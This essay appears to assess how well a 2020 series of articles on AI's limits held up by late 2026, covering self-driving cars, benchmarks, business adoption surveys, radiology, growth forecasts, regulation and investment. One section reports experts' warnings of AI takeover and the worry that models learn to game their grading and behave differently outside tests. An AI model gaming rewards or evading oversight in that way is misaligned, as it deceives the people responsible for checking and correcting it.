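Waymo managed this partly by making surprises rarer and less dangerous. Its cars carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as well as cameras. They use detailed maps prepared in advance and stay within chosen areas, and staff can advise them when they get stuck. If "full self-driving" means going anywhere a person could drive, Cummings may still be right that the technology of 2020 would not achieve it. She thought less ambitious projects were more realistic, and the ones Cross described were for places like airports and retirement villages. But Waymo serves large parts of major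 cities on unmodified roads. It already had the maps and extra sensors when Cross was writing.

Chris Urmson, who once led the project that became Waymo, made a better forecast than the enthusiasts or Cross. In 2019 he expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the next 30 to 50 years.

### Understanding and usefulness

Cross claimed that chatbots have only a "shallow appearance of understanding" and that this will limit their usefulness. The second claim follows from the first only if valuable work requires the kind of understanding chatbots lack. Cross half admitted this when he wrote that a translation system can be useful without being better than a professional.

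Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, rejects even the first claim. He argues that meaning is a matter of degree, and that knowing a word's meaning consists of knowing its connections to other words and to things. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one and heard it played knows the word well, but someone who has only read that it resembles an oboe still knows some of its meaning. By this definition, language models learn meanings, though often incomplete ones. Manning still expected them to lack a human-level ability for careful logical or causal reasoning.

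Marcus was more sceptical in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He and a colleague had given GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus argued that the scaling laws measured how well models predict words rather than how well they comprehend, and that larger models were already showing smaller gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Brooks told IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that language models are good at producing what an answer should sound like, which is different from what it should be.

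Whoever is right about understanding, AI has become far more useful than Cross expected. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. There is also evidence that AI can do difficult work, which popularity alone does not prove. When Phan and colleagues released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert questions across many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

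The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is therefore valid whether or not Claude understood it, and it shows that Manning set the limit on logical reasoning too low, at least for mathematics. Marcus could reply that the checker is a symbolic program, but a neural network did much of the work of finding the proof.

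Yet ability remains very uneven. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

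The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a simpler failure. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small, the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. Weaknesses like these limit what people can safely delegate to a model. But any ceiling on the models' abilities would be an odd one, since the same generation can help prove the Riemann hypothesis yet cannot write a research report to Epoch's standard.

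### What counts as a breakthrough

Cross said the limits were fundamental only "without another breakthrough". Marcus and Brooks wanted something different in kind from ordinary deep learning, such as symbolic rules or built-in structure. If that is what counts as a breakthrough, it has not come. The leading models are still neural networks that learn mostly by predicting text, and their basic design, the transformer, dates from 2017. Yet they have passed limits that Cross thought fundamental, so on this reading he was wrong.

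On a looser reading, any big advance counts as a breakthrough. The best candidate is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which from 2024 made models much better at long chains of reasoning. Size alone therefore does not explain the progress. But reinforcement learning was already well known in 2020, and DeepMind had used it to train its Go program. If a new use of a known technique is a breakthrough, the proviso would excuse almost any failed forecast of a limit, because whatever overcame the limit would count as one.

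With the proviso, Cross's conclusion may still hold, but his reasoning does not. He thought the systems would fail because they link inputs to outputs statistically, and today's systems still do that.

A weaker version of the claim has held up better. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental, according to The Yale Review. His view is close to Cross's complaint, and he builds such systems himself. Poor generalization would help explain why self-driving cars still drive into roadworks after hundreds of millions of miles. It makes progress more expensive, since developers have to cover more situations in training, but it has not stopped progress so far.

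### The threat to human survival

Cross mentioned the fear that AI might threaten humanity's survival in only a clause, calling it even more overblown than fears about jobs. The implied reason is that machines that reason badly and cannot handle surprises are not dangerous on that scale. Brooks had argued more fully in 2019 that any machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car, so general intelligence must be at least as hard to achieve as driving. Since Urmson expected driverless cars to take decades to spread, general intelligence would take at least as long, and nobody could yet say anything sensible about its dangers.

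The argument's weak point is the step from general intelligence to danger. A system could do great harm with only certain human abilities, such as planning, persuasion or writing software. Machines also don't acquire abilities in the order that people do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came nine days after California's freeway ban.

Hinton said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the same audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported both remarks in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.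 Models could do this without understanding the world as people do. Brittleness could make the problem worse, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in situations unlike the tests.

The Yale Review makes the sceptical case. Chatbots call themselves "I", which encourages people to see them as individual minds that might go rogue. Some scholars instead compare AI with the printing press, libraries and bureaucracy, and call it a "normal technology" that will change society greatly but gradually. Governments could regulate its uses much as they regulate new medical devices. This is a useful warning against reading human motives into software, but it does not fully answer the worry about training, because a model can learn to pursue a high score at its users' expense without any humanlike desire for power. Christiano's three-year period ends in late 2029.

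## Adoption, growth and the forecast of an AI autumn

Cross expected companies to take up AI slowly even where the technology worked. *Businesses are finding AI hard to adopt* contrasts most firms with internet giants such as Google and Netflix, whose algorithms refine search results and recommend films with very little human help. Two surveys of managers provided the evidence that other companies had been disappointed.

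### What the surveys measured

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed 2,555 people in 97 countries. *Winning With AI* (Ransbotham, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2019) reports that seven out of ten companies had seen little or no effect from AI. Of the organisations that had invested significantly in AI, 40% reported no gains.

Cristobalrn's Spanish summary of the article gives the 70% as a share of AI projects, but the survey counted companies. The difference matters because 32% of the organisations had not adopted AI and another 30% had not gone beyond pilot projects, so AI could not have affected them much. The figure for heavy investors is a better measure of disappointment, and it means 60% of them did report gains.

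The other survey, by the consultancy PwC, produced a more dramatic figure, with the share of companies planning to deploy AI falling from 20% to 4% in a year. But the 4% were only those who chose "plan to deploy enterprise-wide" from five possible answers, according to the business publication CFO. Another 13% planned to use AI in several areas, 18% already did, 23% were running pilots and 42% were investigating. PwC's *Predicting AI's business priorities in 2020* shows that all 1,062 executives worked at American companies that were already investigating or introducing AI. PwC expected the pause to be short. Its *2019 AI predictions* (2018) describes the previous year's respondents as 1,001 "AI-savvy" executives, about three-quarters of them at firms with revenue of at least $1bn.

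The share of companies already using AI in several areas also fell, from 27% to 18%, then recovered to 25% in the next survey, described in PwC's *Navigating the top 5 AI trends facing your business*. Companies rarely scrap a third of their working systems one year and replace most of them the next. With random samples of about 1,000, chance would seldom produce a swing of more than four points. More likely, different kinds of company answered each survey, or managers became stricter about what they called AI.

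Surveys like these can track the mood of interested managers, mostly at large firms, but they can't show how widely an economy uses AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020* (2020), half the respondents said their organisations had adopted AI. By official estimates, 1.6% of American firms used machine learning that year.

Other evidence from 2020 is mixed. *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020* (Vanian, 2021) reports that 26% of respondents to an O'Reilly Media survey had AI products earning revenue, about the same as in 2019, and that some companies had delayed projects because of the pandemic. But *Why do so few businesses see financial gains from using A.I.?* (Kahn, 2020) reports that 57% of companies in BCG and MIT's next survey were piloting or using AI, up from 44% in 2018, though only 10% had made significant financial gains.

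### Why companies were slow

Besides the slowness of large organisations, Cross blamed managers who were impressed by the internet giants and underestimated how hard they would be to copy. Most business problems were also too open-ended for systems that did best on well-bounded tasks. Predicting when an engine will need maintenance is a good first project, because the data are specific and the savings easy to measure. With a vaguer task, people still have to make the difficult judgements, which reduces the savings.

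Even the internet giants relied on human moderators, and when the pandemic forced them to send those moderators home, they warned that their automated systems might make more mistakes or respond more slowly. Cross concluded that AI works best when people support it.

BCG, a consultancy, reckoned that algorithms account for 10% of the effort in a successful AI project, data and computing systems for 20%, and changes to the organisation and its processes for 70%. These proportions are a rule of thumb, but the next six years provided a test of the idea that organisation matters more than technology. Algorithms improved enormously, so adoption and profits should have risen quickly if algorithms had been the main obstacle.

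### Use and returns by 2026

The best official source on AI adoption is a fortnightly survey by the United States Census Bureau. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use "in any business function", which immediately raised the reported share and made it not directly comparable with earlier figures. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it averaged about 41% over six surveys, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

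Other measures are much higher. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, explains that the Census Bureau gives a firm with three employees as much weight as one with 30,000, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Surveys of workers, or of firms weighted by their size, give large employers more influence. The payments company Ramp counts only its own customers that pay for AI, which excludes free tools and businesses that don't use Ramp. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against treating these figures as competing estimates of the same quantity.

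| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American firms that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| American workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| American workers who use it at work every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| American workers whose employer uses some form of AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Ramp's business customers that pay for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |

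Returns have lagged behind use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of the executives' firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026 was more favourable. Benaich reports that 37% of its respondents credited AI with some increase in earnings. That figure reflects the respondents' own judgement, and nobody knows what their companies would have earned without AI.

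The Economist has returned to slow adoption several times. *Your employer is (probably) unprepared for artificial intelligence* (2023) compares AI with the tractor, which only 4% of American farms had in 1920 and fewer than half had in the 1950s. It argues that the largest benefits will come when firms reorganise around the technology. *Why your company is struggling to scale up generative AI* (2024) cites a Deloitte survey in which just 8% of firms had deployed more than half of their experiments. In 2025 the magazine discussed the view of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology". Like Cross, they compare AI with electricity, and expect its effects to take decades because people and institutions adapt more slowly than inventors work.

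This part of his argument has lasted much better than the technical part. The delay persisted after the models improved, which suggests that he was right to count slow organisations as a separate obstacle. A company can now subscribe to a capable model in minutes, without collecting labelled data or hiring specialists, but it still has to decide which data the model may access and who checks its work. A Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima similarly argues that a model needs the right data, permissions and human supervisors, and that these differ between companies. Still, AI is spreading faster than the tractor did, and the Census figure rose by more than 40% in the 11 months to October 2026.

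### Radiologists and other workers

In 2016 Hinton said deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still employ many radiologists. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 of them, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

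The shortage Cross mentioned also continued. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. A study of three Canadian hospitals found that it took 36% of radiologists' time. The rest went on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Faster reading can also encourage doctors to order more scans.

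Surveys of firms show no large loss of jobs in other occupations either. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, according to Tabarrok. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. But total employment can hold steady while particular groups lose jobs. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported, using payroll records, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Cross was right about radiologists for the first six years, but the Stanford result, if it lasts, would be an early sign of the displacement he doubted.

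### An extra China by 2030

PwC derived its $16trn figure in its 2017 report, *Sizing the prize*. Its economists estimated how much AI would raise productivity, and how much more people would buy if AI made products better and more personal. They put these estimates into a model of the world economy that calculates how prices, wages and trade adjust. In the model, AI raised global GDP in 2030 by up to 14%, or $15.7trn, of which $6.6trn came from productivity and $9.1trn from consumer demand.

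Nobody can observe the gain directly, because it is the difference between the real 2030 and a hypothetical one. Spread evenly over 13 years, though, 14% is about one percentage point of extra growth a year. There is no sign of that in the world economy. According to the International Monetary Fund, it grew by a little over 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with an average of 3.7% in the first two decades of the century. American labour productivity, however, grew by more than 2% a year over the same period, up from about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed, but so may new investment and workers changing jobs after the pandemic.

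The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years. PwC's figures imply a world economy of about $112trn in 2030 without the 14% gain it forecast from AI, so even if every firm matched that 0.8%, the extra output would be about $0.9trn. Executives may be too cautious, and their answers leave out companies that do not exist yet. But for the whole 14% to arrive between 2027 and 2030, world growth would have to double for four years. Cross called the forecast "implausible", and that description still fits, although much more capable AI could abruptly speed up growth and prove him wrong.

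### Limits set by people

In the closing article, *Humans will add to AI's limitations*, Cross argued that people could turn against AI because of its strengths as well as its weaknesses. Governments and companies were using its ability to find patterns in ways that directly affected ordinary people, who in democracies could object.

On 5 February 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system that combined records from several departments to detect tax and benefit fraud. The court held that the state had failed to balance its duty to fight fraud against its duty to protect privacy. Cross also cited research on predictive policing software, which uses past records to suggest where to send officers. Researchers at New York University's law school and the AI Now Institute examined 13 jurisdictions, including Chicago and New Orleans, and warned that software trained on racially biased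 records could reinforce the bias. Even in China, 74% of respondents to one survey disliked the growing use of facial recognition.

The European Union's AI Act later addressed several of these concerns. Since February 2025 it has banned software that uses only a personal profile to predict whether someone will commit a crime, banned face databases built by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, and restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for other high-risk uses, due in August 2026, by up to 16 months.

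American restrictions have been less orderly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In September the country's two largest school districts, New York and Los Angeles, announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI. New York's covers only elementary and middle schools, as Education Week explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Local opposition had also blocked or delayed $64bn of American data-centre projects by March 2025, according to the research project Data Center Watch.

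Cross was therefore right that people would impose limits, but the article's subheading also predicted that these limits would slow progress. They have slowed particular uses. For example, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe for about nine months after privacy regulators objected. But there is little sign that they have slowed the technology as a whole, since models kept improving and the blocked or delayed data centres were worth much less than a single year's investment. Regulation also does not seem to be the main reason some firms do not use AI. When the Census Bureau first asked these firms for their reasons, the most common answer was that AI did not apply to their business.

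### Winter, autumn or neither

Neither "AI winter" nor "AI autumn" has an official definition. A reasonable definition of a winter would require investment to fall by at least half and stay low for several years, while research shrinks and the field's reputation suffers. An autumn would be milder, with a year or more of flat or falling investment and widespread disappointment but no collapse.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, reports private investment for most of the period. Each edition revises earlier totals, so each yearly change in the table comes from the edition that first reported it. The figures for 2025 and 2026 measure different things and cannot be compared with the rest.

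| Year | Investment | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Up 9% | Surveys of business use mixed |
| 2021 | More than doubled | GitHub previewed Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers |
| 2022 | Down 27% | Research papers up only about 1%; ChatGPT released in November |
| 2023 | Down about 7% | Funding for generative AI up almost eightfold |
| 2024 | Up about 45% | Nobel prizes for Hinton and for two DeepMind researchers |
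| 2025 | Big technology firms spent about $400bn | The Economist wrote of a "trough of disillusionment" |
| 2026 | Largest cloud companies on course to issue over $300bn of bonds | Business use still rising |

The dip in AI funding in 2022 and 2023 is the nearest thing to an autumn. It followed the largest boom on record and came two years after Cross saw signs of an autumn in 2020. AI's limits were probably not the main cause. Interest rates had risen sharply, and venture funding for start-ups of all kinds fell by about 35% in 2022, according to the research firm CB Insights. Funding for AI fell by less than the average across start-up sectors. AI research never shrank, and the field's reputation was soon higher than ever.

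Disappointment with AI returned in 2025, but spending didn't fall. In *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, The Economist revived the Gartner phrase that readers had applied to AI in 2020. Later in the year, its *Investors bet on AI boom* cited a decline in business use in the Census Bureau's survey, and its *Big tech invests $400 billion* discussed whether slow uptake could burst a bubble. Cross had expected enthusiasm to cool as companies discovered what AI couldn't do. Many did discover this, but investors were paying for what they expected future models to do. There has been no AI winter so far, as he forecast, but the autumn he thought had begun didn't arrive either.

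A bust remains possible for financial reasons. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also said share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. In the third quarter OpenAI had revenue of $10bn and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

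Such a bust would look more like the dot-com crash, the comparison Wladawsky-Berger (2020) made, than like the winters of the 1970s and 1980s. Cross ruled out a winter because billions of people already used the technology, but that use would protect existing products better than new research. Companies could keep running their existing models on chips they had already bought, even if lenders refused to finance the next generation.
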